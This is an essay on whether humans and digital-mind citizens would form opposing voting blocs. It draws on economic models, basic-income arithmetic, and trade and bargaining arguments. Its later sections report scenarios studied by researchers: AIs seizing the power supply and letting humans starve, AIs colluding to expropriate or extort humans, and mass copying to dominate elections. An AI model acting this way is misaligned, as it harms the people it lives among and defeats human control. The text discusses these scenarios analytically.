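# Whether the Different Material Needs of Humans and Digital Minds Would Divide a Shared Democracy

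## Two kinds of citizen and how political divisions form

A digital mind is a computer-based system with interests of its own. It could be an artificial intelligence or an emulated human brain, meaning a program that copies the workings of a brain closely enough to think as that brain would. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any digital mind exists today, and no country lets one vote. If digital minds did become citizens, they would need computer chips, electricity, storage and backups, while human citizens would still need food, health care and a habitable climate. Since much of democratic politics concerns who gets what, these differences might split the electorate into a human camp and a digital camp, and the same split might return in every dispute over budgets, energy, land or the environment. But the camps might not form, because human voters also have different needs,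 and many of those differences never turn into parties.

### One electorate, two kinds of voter

Suppose one state with one electorate, in which biological and digital citizens each cast a vote of equal weight. A digital citizen is a digital mind with full political rights, including the vote. The case is hypothetical. (Saudi Arabia did grant citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but nobody has shown that Sophia has interests of its own, so the robot is not a digital citizen in this sense.)

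*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) considers two kinds of system that might qualify as digital minds. The first is a whole-brain emulation, which mirrors the causal structure of a brain at some chosen level of detail. Emulations of human brains may be decades away, if they ever come. Researchers have only recently begun to simulate the nervous system of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, and their simulations are imperfect and cover only a few of its behaviours. The second kind is a near-term successor of today's language models, more capable and better at pursuing goals on its own. An emulation might keep many human tastes and attachments, while an AI system need not have any. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, which is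 a reason to be careful about treating them as one interest group.

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and whether a computer program could have it is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) present all their claims in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* as tentative. They hold that silicon could support conscious experience as well as neurons do, but find it unclear whether present systems are conscious to any degree. They also acknowledge considerable disagreement about the criteria for both consciousness and moral status.

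Whether digital minds should have the vote is also disputed. Democratic theorists have two main principles for deciding who belongs to the demos, the body of people entitled to vote. The all-affected principle admits everyone whose interests the state's decisions affect, and the all-subjected principle admits everyone whom its laws bind. The political theorists Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither principle settles the case of AI, because even existing software could pass on a loose reading. It has goals that a decision can frustrate, in the thin sense in which a virus has goals, and a legislature could make it a legal person tomorrow. They therefore add that a member of the demos must be both a political patient, which for them means having a capacity for conscious experience, and a political agent. Agency requires legal personality and the ability to comply with the law. On a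 more demanding reading it also requires the ability to judge whether the law's authority is legitimate, and they are unsure that AI will ever have that ability. A machine that suffers but cannot deliberate would fail the combined test, as would one that reasons well about morality but feels nothing. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on AI ethics, rejects legal personality for any artefact in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*. She holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to a human, so making one a legal person would wreck both justice and democracy. Her short open letter asserts this impossibility and leaves the argument to longer papers, while Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubt that a being's origin is relevant. Bryson's other objection is harder to set aside, because it would hold even if an artefact could be a peer. If an artefact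 that can be replicated quickly held legal responsibility, it would become an instrument of power for whoever has the capital to make more of it.

Equal votes presuppose an answer to that problem, because a digital citizen with enough hardware could become a thousand digital citizens before an election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention a possible rule requiring anyone who creates duplicates to share voting power with them. The hypothetical state must have adopted something similar. Otherwise the size of its electorate would depend on hardware purchases, and a theory of voting blocs would be of little help. Such a rule still doesn't settle how many digital citizens there are, and a digital camp with 3 per cent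 of the votes poses a very different problem from one with 90 per cent.

A digital mind that passes the stricter test for admission can judge whether a law is legitimate, so it can presumably also vote on grounds other than its own need for electricity.

### What each kind needs

A material need is a physical input or condition without which a being can't live or run, or can only do so badly. The table compares the main ones. Compute is processing capacity, meaning the chips a digital mind runs on and the time it gets on them. A backup is a stored copy from which someone can restore a digital mind.

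| | Human citizens | Digital citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, and heating in cold weather | Electricity |
| Upkeep | Health care | Compute, with repair and replacement of chips |
| Shelter | Housing | Data centres with cooling |
| Surroundings | Habitable climate, clean air, drinking water | Conditions in which hardware and power grid keep working |
| Continuity | No equivalent | Storage and backups |
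| Protection | Safety from violence and disease | Safety from intrusion, deletion and unauthorised copying |

The strangest difference is in the row on continuity. A human who goes without food for three months dies. A digital mind that goes without electricity for three months can start again where it left off if its storage survives, so a power cut resembles a coma more than a famine. If the storage and every backup are lost, the mind cannot be restarted. Bostrom and Shulman compare a breach of computer security, in a society where most people are digital, to a risk of mass murder. They also leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is the same person or a new one, so even a good backup may not preserve the original person.

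Physical surroundings also matter more to humans than to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind need not suffer from bad weather, pollution, disease or ageing, although its hardware must still be kept somewhere safe from flooding.

Different needs alone don't make humans and digital minds rivals. Rivalry depends partly on cost and partly on supply. An individual's subsistence cost is the least income that keeps them alive or running for a given time, and Shulman and Bostrom expect it to be far lower for many digital minds than for humans. A fixed factor is an input, such as land, whose supply nobody can readily increase. If farms and data centres want the same fixed factor, more for one means less for the other, even though they serve different needs. The extent of this competition depends on the physical amounts of energy and land each kind would use.

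### From a difference to a division

An issue dimension is a line that orders voters and parties by their positions on one or more policies. A familiar example is the left–right scale for taxes and public spending. Election results also depend on salience, the weight that voters give an issue when they choose how to vote. Every digital citizen might oppose a new hospital and still vote for the party that promises to build it, if they cared more about something else in its programme.

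A cleavage is a lasting social division that has become a basis for political organisation and voting. Political scientists commonly look for three things: a social trait that distinguishes the sides, a sense of belonging together on each side, and organisations that act for them. Humans and digital minds would meet the first condition from the start, but the other two would not follow automatically. Left-handed people, for example, need different scissors but have never formed a major political party.

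The best-known account of how such divisions produced parties, Lipset and Rokkan's *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), traces the parties of Western Europe to four old conflicts: between the political centre and the outlying regions, between state and church, between landed and industrial interests, and between owners and workers. The last two concern how people make a living, so there is some precedent for a division based on material needs. The conflict between state and church also produced lasting parties, though it had little to do with material needs.

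Divisions such as religion and income can reinforce each other or cut across each other. Suppose a country has 100 voters, of whom 60 are Catholic and 40 are Protestant, and 60 are poor and 40 are rich. If all the Catholics are poor and all the Protestants are rich, the cleavages are reinforcing, meaning that they put the same people on the same side each time. If 36 Catholics and 24 Protestants are poor, then 60% of each church is poor and the cleavages are cross-cutting, meaning that they separate people who are allies on another question. A poor Catholic then sides with rich Catholics over church schools and against them over income tax. Most countries lie between these extremes, and political scientists have devised several ways to measure where a country falls.

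In a mixed electorate, disputes over budgets, energy, land and the environment would reinforce one another if nearly all digital citizens took one side in each dispute and nearly all humans took the other. Income would cut across the human–digital divide if both groups had similar proportions of rich and poor members. The divide would also weaken if citizens of the same kind disagreed, for example if some digital citizens wanted cheap electricity above all and others cared more about security.

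### Why overlap is thought to matter

The worry about a single dominant division is older than modern parties. In *Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) assumed that a developed country contains landed, manufacturing, mercantile and monied interests, among many smaller ones, and he called regulating them the principal task of modern legislation. He noted that nobody may be the judge in his own cause, yet legislators who vote on a tax or a tariff are parties to the case they decide. His remedy was a large republic with many interests, where a majority is less likely to share one motive for oppressing everybody else. A human–digital division that replaced all the others would undo this remedy, because whichever kind had more votes would judge its own claim to land and electricity in every session.

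Later writers looked for the remedy in the mixed loyalties of individual voters. The term "cross-cutting" goes back to the sociologist Georg Simmel, who in *Soziologie* (1908) described modern individuals as members of several intersecting social circles. Seymour Martin Lipset applied this idea to politics in *Political Man* (1960), arguing that mixed loyalties moderate conflict because a voter with ties to both camps has something to lose if either one crushes the other.

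Robert Dahl's pluralist theory of democracy descends directly from Madison's argument. It holds that if a majority is a coalition that forms for one question and breaks up on the next, today's losers can expect to win on something else, and so have a reason to accept the result. Suppose that in the country of 100 voters, the Catholics win the vote on schools and the poor win the vote on tax, each by 60 to 40. Under reinforcing cleavages, 40 people lose both votes. Under cross-cutting cleavages, only the 16 rich Protestants do. If a third question divided the voters 60 to 40, independently of the other two, only about six people would lose all three votes. Under reinforcing cleavages, the same 40 people lose every vote, however many questions come up.

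Parties complicate this arithmetic about votes. Lipset and Rokkan observed that most Western parties that aim for a majority are conglomerates, whose member groups differ on a wide range of issues but hold together because they dislike the other camps more than they dislike one another. Humans who disagreed about almost everything could therefore still form a human party if they were hostile enough to digital citizens. Cross-cutting interests make such a party harder to keep together, but they do not rule it out.

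The theory has other weak points. Much of it went untested for a couple of decades for lack of data. Lipset and Rokkan also believed that the party systems of the 1960s were more or less frozen, which Hooghe and Marks (2024) recount in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages* turned out to be wrong. This arguably makes the theory easier to apply to newcomers, since new cleavages can displace old ones. It also means that a human–digital cleavage, if one formed, need not last.

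A more serious doubt is whether cleavage theory's assumptions about voters would still hold. According to Hooghe and Marks, the theory starts from the premise that most people pay little attention to politics and understand little of what the parties contest; features of life they take for granted, such as gender, schooling and work, nudge them in one direction. A digital citizen, however, might read every bill. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI advice could make politics more about conflicting values and interests and less about factual disagreement. If so, a well-informed electorate might see its material interests more clearly and divide over them more sharply, or it might notice alliances that inattentive voters miss, and cleavage theory does not predict which would happen.

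### Three answers to the question

Almost nothing seems to have been written on whether material needs would divide human and digital voters, though this is hard to confirm because the topic has no settled name. Related work tends not to address the question. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that votes on legislation according to its owner's preferences, so the AI is a delegate and does not vote on needs of its own. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg ask who should get a vote, but not what the new voters would vote for. The arguments therefore have to draw on the philosophy of digital minds, economic models of growth and trade, data on energy and land, and political science, which has so far studied only human voters.

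Three views are worth testing. The first is that different needs would split the electorate in two, because each kind of citizen would keep paying for things that only the other kind uses. This view rests largely on Shulman and Bostrom, who warn that fast-copying digital minds could become an enormous majority with a democratic claim to control transfer payments and property. The second is that humans and digital minds would share the same grid, land and economy and would trade with each other, so most disputes would have both kinds of citizen on each side. The third is that needs do not decide political positions, since citizens also vote based on values, identity and party loyalty.

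The disagreement depends partly on physical facts, such as whether humans and digital minds would compete for the same resources in fixed supply, and on what scale. It also depends on economic questions, such as whether digital citizens would differ in wealth as much as humans do, and whether their low subsistence cost would push human incomes down or make human goods cheaper. The remaining questions are political. Even if budgets, energy, land and climate each divided humans from digital minds a little, democratic politics would split along that line only if someone combined those disputes into one and voters cared about it more than any other issue.

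## The view that different needs would split the electorate in two

The argument that voters would split into a human camp and a digital camp can start from the cost of supporting each citizen. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds would be so cheap to run and so easy to copy that ordinary egalitarian rules would give them most public money. They consider the ethical question of what digital minds would be entitled to and don't discuss voting. But in a mixed electorate, candidates could seek digital minds' votes by promising to honour those entitlements.

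### Cheap minds that multiply

The difference in living costs between humans and digital minds would probably widen above subsistence, because houses and transport cost more than the virtual goods that would serve the same purpose for a digital mind. A digital citizen would also get little direct benefit from cancer wards or cleaner air, which many humans expect their taxes to pay for.

A human takes about two decades to grow up and start work, while a copy of a digital mind can start at once. With enough hardware, a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Copying is profitable as long as a new mind earns more than its hardware costs, so competition among copies could push wages down towards the cost of keeping a machine running. Shulman and Bostrom warn that humans might not survive on such wages. Obsolete digital minds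 might not either, if they need more hardware than the newest edition to do the same work.

A digital mind that is cheap to run may still want a lot of resources. With twice the hardware, it could run about twice as fast and fit two years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think these gains would stay nearly proportional to spending until speeds approach the limits of technology, whereas a human benefits much less from a second income than from a first. Digital minds would also have reason to fear replacement. Anyone who owns scarce hardware can profit by erasing an old mind and running a newer one in its place, so many digital citizens might face early deletion unless the state paid to keep them running. They might vote with that in mind, much as older humans consider their pensions when they vote.

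### Dividing a basic income

Suppose a government sets aside $2 trillion a year for a universal basic income. If its only citizens are 100 million humans, each gets $20,000. If 900 million digital citizens with an equal claim join them, everyone gets $2,000. Suppose a human needs at least $10,000 a year to live and a digital mind needs $500. (These figures are illustrative; Shulman and Bostrom make the argument without numbers.) The $2,000 payment is then four times what a digital citizen needs, but only a fifth of what a human needs.

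Another egalitarian rule, which aims at equal benefit per dollar, is worse for humans than an equal cheque. For $500 the government can keep a digital mind running for a year or a human alive for 18 days, so under this rule the money goes to digital minds first and humans get what is left.

A third option is to cover everyone's subsistence and share out the remainder. The fund is large enough at these prices, since subsistence costs $1 trillion for all the humans and $450 billion for all the digital minds.

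| How the $2 trillion is divided | Each human gets | Each digital citizen gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Subsistence first, remainder shared equally | $10,550 | $1,050 |
| Digital citizens only | $0 | $2,222 |

Nobody has to starve in this example. But digital voters outnumber humans nine to one, and the arrangement that keeps humans alive would leave each digital voter $950 a year worse off than equal shares would, a loss of nearly half. Cutting humans off altogether would gain each digital voter only $222 a year over equal shares. The danger to humans in this example therefore comes less from greed than from a majority that sees nothing wrong with equal shares.

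The fund could grow too, since nine hundred million new workers would produce a lot. If it grew tenfold, to $20 trillion, everyone would get $20,000 again. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the economy so much richer that humans might do very well on 0.01 per cent of its resources. But they also argue that unrestricted copying would make claims on transfers "effectively insatiable". Suppose the $20 trillion fund keeps growing by 20 per cent a year, which no government's revenue has done for long, while the digital population doubles every year. After five years, the fund would be about $50 trillion, and nearly 29 billion claimants would each get about $1,700.

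If a digital mind has no other income, copying remains profitable until the cheque falls to $500. A $2 trillion fund then supports 4 billion citizens and a $20 trillion fund supports 40 billion, but a human receives $500 in either case. This is Malthus's argument about population and food, applied to a population that can grow as fast as software can be copied. If digital minds also earn wages, copying can continue after the cheque drops below $500, leaving humans with even less.

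The argument depends on digital minds being able to reproduce without restriction. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society with digital minds could keep a universal safety net only if it regulated reproduction in the short run, whereas human societies face that problem only in the very long run. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Any welfare state would soon restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. It would then be hard to call similar limits on digital minds discriminatory.

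But limits on copying would give the electorate another thing to fight over, since they would benefit humans and restrict digital citizens. Digital citizens might not all object, though. Every new claimant reduces the cheques of existing ones, so a digital citizen who regards a copy as a stranger has the same reason as a human to want a quota. One who regards the copy as itself would see copying as a way to get a second cheque. How digital citizens vote on copying might therefore depend on what they believe about personal identity.

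### Votes over transfers and property

Humans might try to protect themselves from a digital majority by owning property, since a human with a farm and a house needs no basic income. But a majority that can rewrite the laws on land ownership, inheritance or wealth taxes can take this protection away.

A voting rule that splits one vote among copies of a digital mind might prevent a digital majority from forming. Humans could then outvote a much larger population of digital minds, but just as many minds would need money, so the quarrel over the fund would remain.

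Humans would also need a reason to favour themselves, and Shulman and Bostrom consider several. States already give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, but this precedent doesn't apply when the digital minds are citizens. People may owe more to those who share their community and social life, but an AI that works as someone's adviser or assistant may be closer to them than most of their human compatriots. Humans could appeal to loyalty to their own species, which some philosophers defend. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and observe that people have used similar positions to justify oppressing other humans.

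A human party that asked for larger cheques for humans would have to appeal to voters as humans. Digital citizens with nothing else in common would then share a grievance. The dispute over transfers could therefore create the sense of belonging that a political cleavage needs, and someone would then have good reason to organise around it.

### Korinek's economy of humans and machines

The basic-income example takes the size of the fund and the price of food as given. Both would change as digital minds multiplied, and an economic model can show how. Economists usually treat humans as agents who consume and machines as objects people invest in. The economist Anton Korinek drops this distinction in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). In his model, humans and machines both supply labour and absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. He explains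 in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same.

Let *h* stand for humans and *m* for machines. *L* is the amount of labour each kind supplies, *A* is how productive that labour is, and *T* is a fixed factor, such as land or energy. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, writes total output as

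Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

where *F* is the technology that turns labour and land into goods. All the output goes to one kind or the other, so if *X* is what each kind absorbs in total,

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y

This second equation is the market-clearing condition. With many goods, *X* and *Y* become lists of quantities, with bread on the human list, chips on the machine list, and electricity on both.

The size of each population depends on what its members absorb. If *N* is the number of one kind, *x* is the amount each member absorbs and *N′* is the number in the next period, then

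N′ = G(x) × N

where *G* is a growth function that differs between humans and machines. When *G* equals 1, the population stays the same size, and the amount absorbed at that point is the subsistence level, *s*.

Nothing so far makes the two kinds rivals. If machines add more to *Y* than they absorb, there is more left for humans. To see when rivalry begins, take Korinek's simplest case, with one good and work that either kind can do:

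Y = Tᵅ (AʰLʰ + AᵐLᵐ)¹⁻ᵅ

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and in a competitive economy it is the share of output that goes to the owners of land. Employers pay each worker what that worker adds to output, so a machine that does twice as much work as a human earns twice as much. Machines multiply as long as they earn more than their upkeep. If they own no land, they stop when their wage has fallen to *sᵐ*, and the human wage is then

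wʰ = sᵐ × Aʰ/Aᵐ

A human earns what it would cost to run enough machines to do the same job. If a machine does as much work as a human and costs $2,000 a year to run, human wages fall to $2,000. If machines then become four times as productive at the same cost, human wages fall to $500. Humans can live on their wages only if they do at least as much work per dollar of upkeep as machines do.

The income that humans lose in wages goes to landowners as rent. When α is one half, the fourfold rise in machine productivity that cuts the human wage to a quarter also quadruples the total rent on land, so a human who owns enough land is better off. Korinek shows that if humans own all of the fixed factor, and machines do enough work per dollar of upkeep, the economy can support more humans with machines than without them. He describes the machines in this economy as either human property or "emancipated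 but broke". With α at one half, machines must do more than twice as much work per dollar of upkeep as humans do. Below that threshold, machines cannot earn enough to cover their upkeep, and any that survive use resources that would otherwise have supported humans.

Digital citizens would not stay poor if they could save, and a state that grants them full citizenship can hardly forbid them to own land. Once machines own some land, their rent pays for further copying, and human wages fall further. For the general version of the model, Korinek derives what he calls an iron law, that human wages and the human population shrink towards zero as machines become ever more productive. He finds that humans survive in three cases: if machines have no property rights and humans keep all the rent, if machines have no use for the fixed factors that go into human goods, or if machines need something that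 only human labour can produce.

Granting citizenship to digital minds more or less gives up the protection based on property rights. If the physical and economic exceptions also fail, humans need a policy to protect them. Korinek suggests a guaranteed subsistence income for humans, a "human reservation" giving them restricted property rights over scarce factors, or efforts to steer technological progress. The first two would require laws that name humans as the beneficiaries, and digital citizens would vote on those laws.

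### When human living costs outrun human income

Human living costs rise relative to income when the prices of the goods humans buy grow faster than their total income from wages, rents and transfers. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become relatively cheaper while energy, food and housing become relatively more expensive. The net effect on a household depends on how much of its budget it spends on each.

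Suppose a human spends $10,000 a year, half on things whose cost is mostly labour and half on things whose cost is mostly land and energy. Machine workers cut the cost of the first half by 80 per cent, to $1,000. If the second half rises in price by less than 80 per cent, the total falls and the human is better off on the same income. If its price triples, the total rises to $16,000. A landowner's rental income also triples, so the harm falls mainly on humans who own nothing scarce.

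The same economy might be booming for a digital citizen. Korinek points out that the goods humans buy contain more human labour than the goods machines buy, so mach
goods should get cheaper faster. Measured in the prices machines pay, the economy grows faster and real interest rates are higher. If savings earn 5 per cent, human goods rise by 3 per cent and digital goods fall by 10 per cent, a human saver gains about 2 per cent in real terms and a digital saver nearly 17 per cent. Voters who judge a government by its economic record would then reach opposite verdicts on the same year. A central bank required to keep prices stable would have to decide which group's prices to count.

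Korinek presented this model in conference slides as a theoretical sketch and did not estimate how large any of its effects would be. His category of "machines" is also much broader than digital citizens. It does not require consciousness, and his examples include computer viruses and large technology companies. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) classes all investment in the United States as machine absorption, so even a new warehouse counts, although no machine wanted it. By this measure, machines absorbed 18 per cent of GDP in the second quarter of 2018, compared with 68 per cent for human consumption and 17 per cent for government spending, which Korinek counts as shared. (The figures exceed 100 per cent because the country imported more than it exported.)

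The same slides compare humans to horses, which worked alongside people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. The number of horses in the United States then collapsed. But horses, unlike humans, couldn't own land or vote for subsidies to support themselves. The model also leaves out elections, so it can show why humans and digital citizens might want different laws but not which laws they would get.

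### Governments that no longer need humans

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think elections would protect human voters less than people suppose if wages fell. They argue that states look after their citizens largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Rentier states are their example of governments without this dependence. These states live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue, tax their people lightly and can ignore them.

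Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, observe that modern tax systems rest on labour income and human consumption, and that advanced AI may erode both. As long as AI only replaces workers, governments can still tax what humans buy. Later, autonomous systems might produce most of the economy's value and consume a growing share of it themselves, and a tax on human consumption might no longer raise enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a stock that is still growing. The right tax rate depends on how heavily humans discount the future. In a mixed democracy, the systems being taxed would also vote, and they would presumably question why only the human discount rate counts.

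Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would not make governments depend on their citizens again. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, but one that hands out wealth produced by AI has leverage over the people who receive it. Markets might also become less responsive to human needs. As the human share of total spending fell, firms could find it unprofitable to maintain the supply chains for resource-intensive human goods. Prices would rise first, and some necessities might eventually become unavailable, even while entertainment stayed cheap. Humans could not count on being needed as customers, because in Korinek's model an economy works well even when machines produce only for other machines.

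Kulveit and colleagues mostly discuss AI systems that have no vote. If digital minds could vote, a government would depend on one group of voters for revenue and spend it on another, and the two groups would be different kinds of being. Taxpayers in democracies already support pensioners, but most taxpayers expect to become pensioners, which softens the conflict. Humans cannot expect to become digital minds unless brain emulation works.

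In the basic-income argument, digital minds are the poor claimants, whereas Kulveit and colleagues treat AI systems as the source of the money. Based on Korinek's model, both could be true, since digital minds together might produce nearly everything while each earns only its upkeep and landowners take the rest. But poor digital citizens and landless humans would then share an interest in taxing land heavily to pay for a bigger fund, and would disagree only over how to divide it. The case that the electorate would split in two is therefore stronger for how the fund is divided than for how large it is.

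The evidence from oil states is also inconclusive. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Its example might mean that an established democracy can survive its revenue shifting to AI, or Norway might have stayed democratic because oil never replaced its workers and soldiers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, whereas people who see a threat to their position usually organise against it. This is a fair objection to the claim that humans would lose power quietly. But it doesn't suggest that a split could be avoided, because humans who organised against their own displacement would form the human camp.

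### What the view has to assume

The argument that humans and digital minds would form two camps depends on lasting scarcity. If digital minds ran on desert sunlight and humans lived off farmland, both populations could grow for a long time without competing for the same resources. Economic growth would also have to lag behind population growth, since in the basic-income example each person's payment shrinks only if the number of claimants grows faster than the fund. An effective limit on copying digital minds would relieve much of the pressure, but people would still disagree about who should bear the limit.

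Different material needs would divide the electorate only if they also affected how its members voted. Korinek assumes that each entity behaves as though it were maximising its own utility or growth, and Shulman and Bostrom show at most that digital minds would have strong claims, not that they would press them. Designers might create minds that are content to see humans favoured. One reply is that selection would favour minds that do press their claims. Bostrom and Shulman warn that under unregulated evolutionary dynamics, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run would override the values of existing electorates. If a few digital minds spent every spare dollar on copies of themselves and voted for whatever paid for more, their descendants could soon outnumber the contented ones. This reply works only where copying is unrestricted and every copy gets a vote.

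The view also requires different disputes to divide voters along the same line. Dividing a basic income, reserving land for humans and choosing a price index would each tend to set humans against digital citizens. A land tax would instead set people without land against people who own it. Obsolete digital minds, whose wages no longer cover their upkeep, would be in much the same trouble as human workers. Leaders trying to keep human voters united in a vote on a land tax would have to persuade landless humans that being human matters more than being landless.

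## The view that shared inputs and trade would keep disputes mixed

Groups that need different things can be easier to satisfy together than groups that need the same things. A human with a spare processor could trade it to a digital mind that has bread, and each would give up something it barely values for something it needs. If humans and digital minds became each other's customers, suppliers and shareholders, a policy that hurt one group would often hurt the other, and most disputes would have members of both groups on each side.

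### A trade that benefits both

Suppose a human wants only food, and a digital mind wants only working server racks to run on. In a day, the human can grow 2 baskets of food or service 2 racks. The digital mind is better at both jobs. With the chips it has, it can run farm machines that grow 16 baskets or robots that service 4 racks.

Now suppose the human agrees to service 2 racks for the digital mind in exchange for 4 baskets of food. The digital mind spends a quarter of its chip time growing the food and uses the rest to service 3 racks itself.

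| | Human's food | Digital mind's working racks |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 2 baskets | 4 racks |
| They trade | 4 baskets | 5 racks |

The digital mind gains by hiring a less productive human to service racks because it can use its own chip time better elsewhere. For each rack it services, it gives up 4 baskets that it could have grown, whereas a human gives up only 1. Economists call this comparative advantage. Both are better off if the digital mind gives the human between 1 and 4 baskets per rack.

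The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think such trade could continue even after AIs surpass humans at every job. A digital mind can copy itself to avoid running short of time, but the copies need chips. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI always has a better use for its chips than maintaining servers, however capable it becomes. Human workers don't need chips, so the AI can save its own by paying humans to do the maintenance. They add that AI labour might be too expensive for many ordinary jobs, and humans would keep hiring one another for those.

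This kind of trade would also divide humans from other humans and digital minds from other digital minds. Cheap food from automated farms would help human technicians who service server racks but ruin human farmers. If cheaper food let the technicians charge less, digital minds that buy repairs would save money, while those that earn a living by operating repair robots would lose work. Human farmers and digital repairers would therefore favor a tax on automated farming, and human technicians and the digital minds that employ them would oppose it.

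The example works only because food and computing depend on different scarce resources. Suppose instead that chips are plentiful and the supply of electricity is fixed. Growing a basket of food takes 2 kilowatt-hours, and robots can service 2 racks using 3. The human could grow 2 baskets alone, so they won't service the racks for less than that. Those baskets take 4 kilowatt-hours to grow, so the digital mind would rather use the robots, and no price suits both. The two also compete for electricity, since the 4 kilowatt-hours that feed the human could run a server instead.

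Salib and Goldstein accept this. They expect an AI that lacks energy to have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Korinek's model has the same weak point, since its humans can survive alongside property-owning machines if the machines have no use for the fixed factors used to produce human goods.

Most real cases would fall somewhere in between, because nearly everything takes some electricity. The effect on trade depends on whether a human worker uses more of the scarce input than the machine that could replace them. Where the supply of a shared input can grow, humans and digital minds both have a reason to vote for more of it. They could agree to build a power station, for example, but still disagree about who gets the power.

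### Why either side would keep its word

Trade also requires each side to trust that the other will deliver. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. They argue for this because humans and AIs with conflicting goals would otherwise have good reason to attack each other, not because of AI welfare.

The argument starts with a single sale. If buyer and seller both keep their promises, each gains 3. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1. Courts change this by making a party that breaks its promise pay damages. Cheating a party that has kept its promise then yields only 2, so both sides prefer to keep their promises.

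The choice of whether to attack the other side has the same structure but much higher stakes. If one side attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. A peace treaty would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Ordinary trade can help because it continues for as long as both sides survive, and at 3 per sale, 1,667 sales are worth more than a successful attack.

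Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of this calculation and suggest that, if it were included, more sales would generally be enough to make up for it. That is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each sale is worth 0.06 per cent less to them than the one before, an endless series of sales is worth exactly 5,000, and if they are any less patient, no number of sales is enough. With one sale a day, they must value next year's gains at about 80 per cent of today's or more. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium in the model, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but each side still has to believe that the other wants peace.

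There is some evidence that trade has this effect among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment closer to the question of voting, Jha and Moses Shayo gave a random group of Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and this group became more likely to vote for peace. But a peaceful country can still have a bitterly divided parliament, and the Israelis in the experiment were not voting on how to share a budget with Palestinians.

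Salib and Goldstein are much less confident about the vote itself. If politics is mainly a way to transfer money between interest groups, they say, giving AIs political rights would be roughly zero-sum. If politics also sets the rules for contracts and property, AIs without a vote might fear that a human government would tax away everything they earned. They note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship usually keep their property without the vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trading with them. They make no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights. Their argument therefore supports a shared market more directly than a shared democracy.

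### A smaller share of a larger economy

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) builds on Salib and Goldstein's idea and proposes letting capable AI agents own themselves, hold property and make contracts. He argues in the comments that a growing AI population would make humans richer while reducing their share of the world's wealth. New workers invent things, give everyone more partners to trade with, and create larger markets, in which firms can produce more cheaply.

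Suppose humans have all of a $100 trillion economy. If AI makes it 50 times larger and the human share falls to 10 per cent, humans will have $500 trillion, five times as much as before. Barnett compares this to immigration, which can reduce native-born people's political and economic influence while raising their living standards. This issue could divide humans, because voters who care mainly about living standards might welcome the change and those who care about control might fight it.

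One commenter objected that AIs with a few rights would multiply and press for more, eventually including the vote, until humans lost control of the future, and argued that it would be better to give them none. Barnett replied that even human growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply the population by more than 10⁴³ in 10,000 years. He suggested a cap on both populations, and also secure property rights, which would slow growth because scarce resources would make each new mind more expensive to run. The commenter doubted that prices would be enough, since whoever creates a mind may leave society to bear most of its long-term cost. Humans also want freedom, not just wealth, and might end up comfortable but without power.

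The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that human property would stay secure. If AIs care nothing for humans, he argued, they would all gain by agreeing to take what humans own, and very competent agents could presumably organise this. Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who explains war between rational enemies as a failure to reach a bargain. Byrnes answered that the bargain here would amount to extortion. As AIs grew stronger, they would lose less in a war and humans would have less to offer, so each new bargain would be worse for humans.

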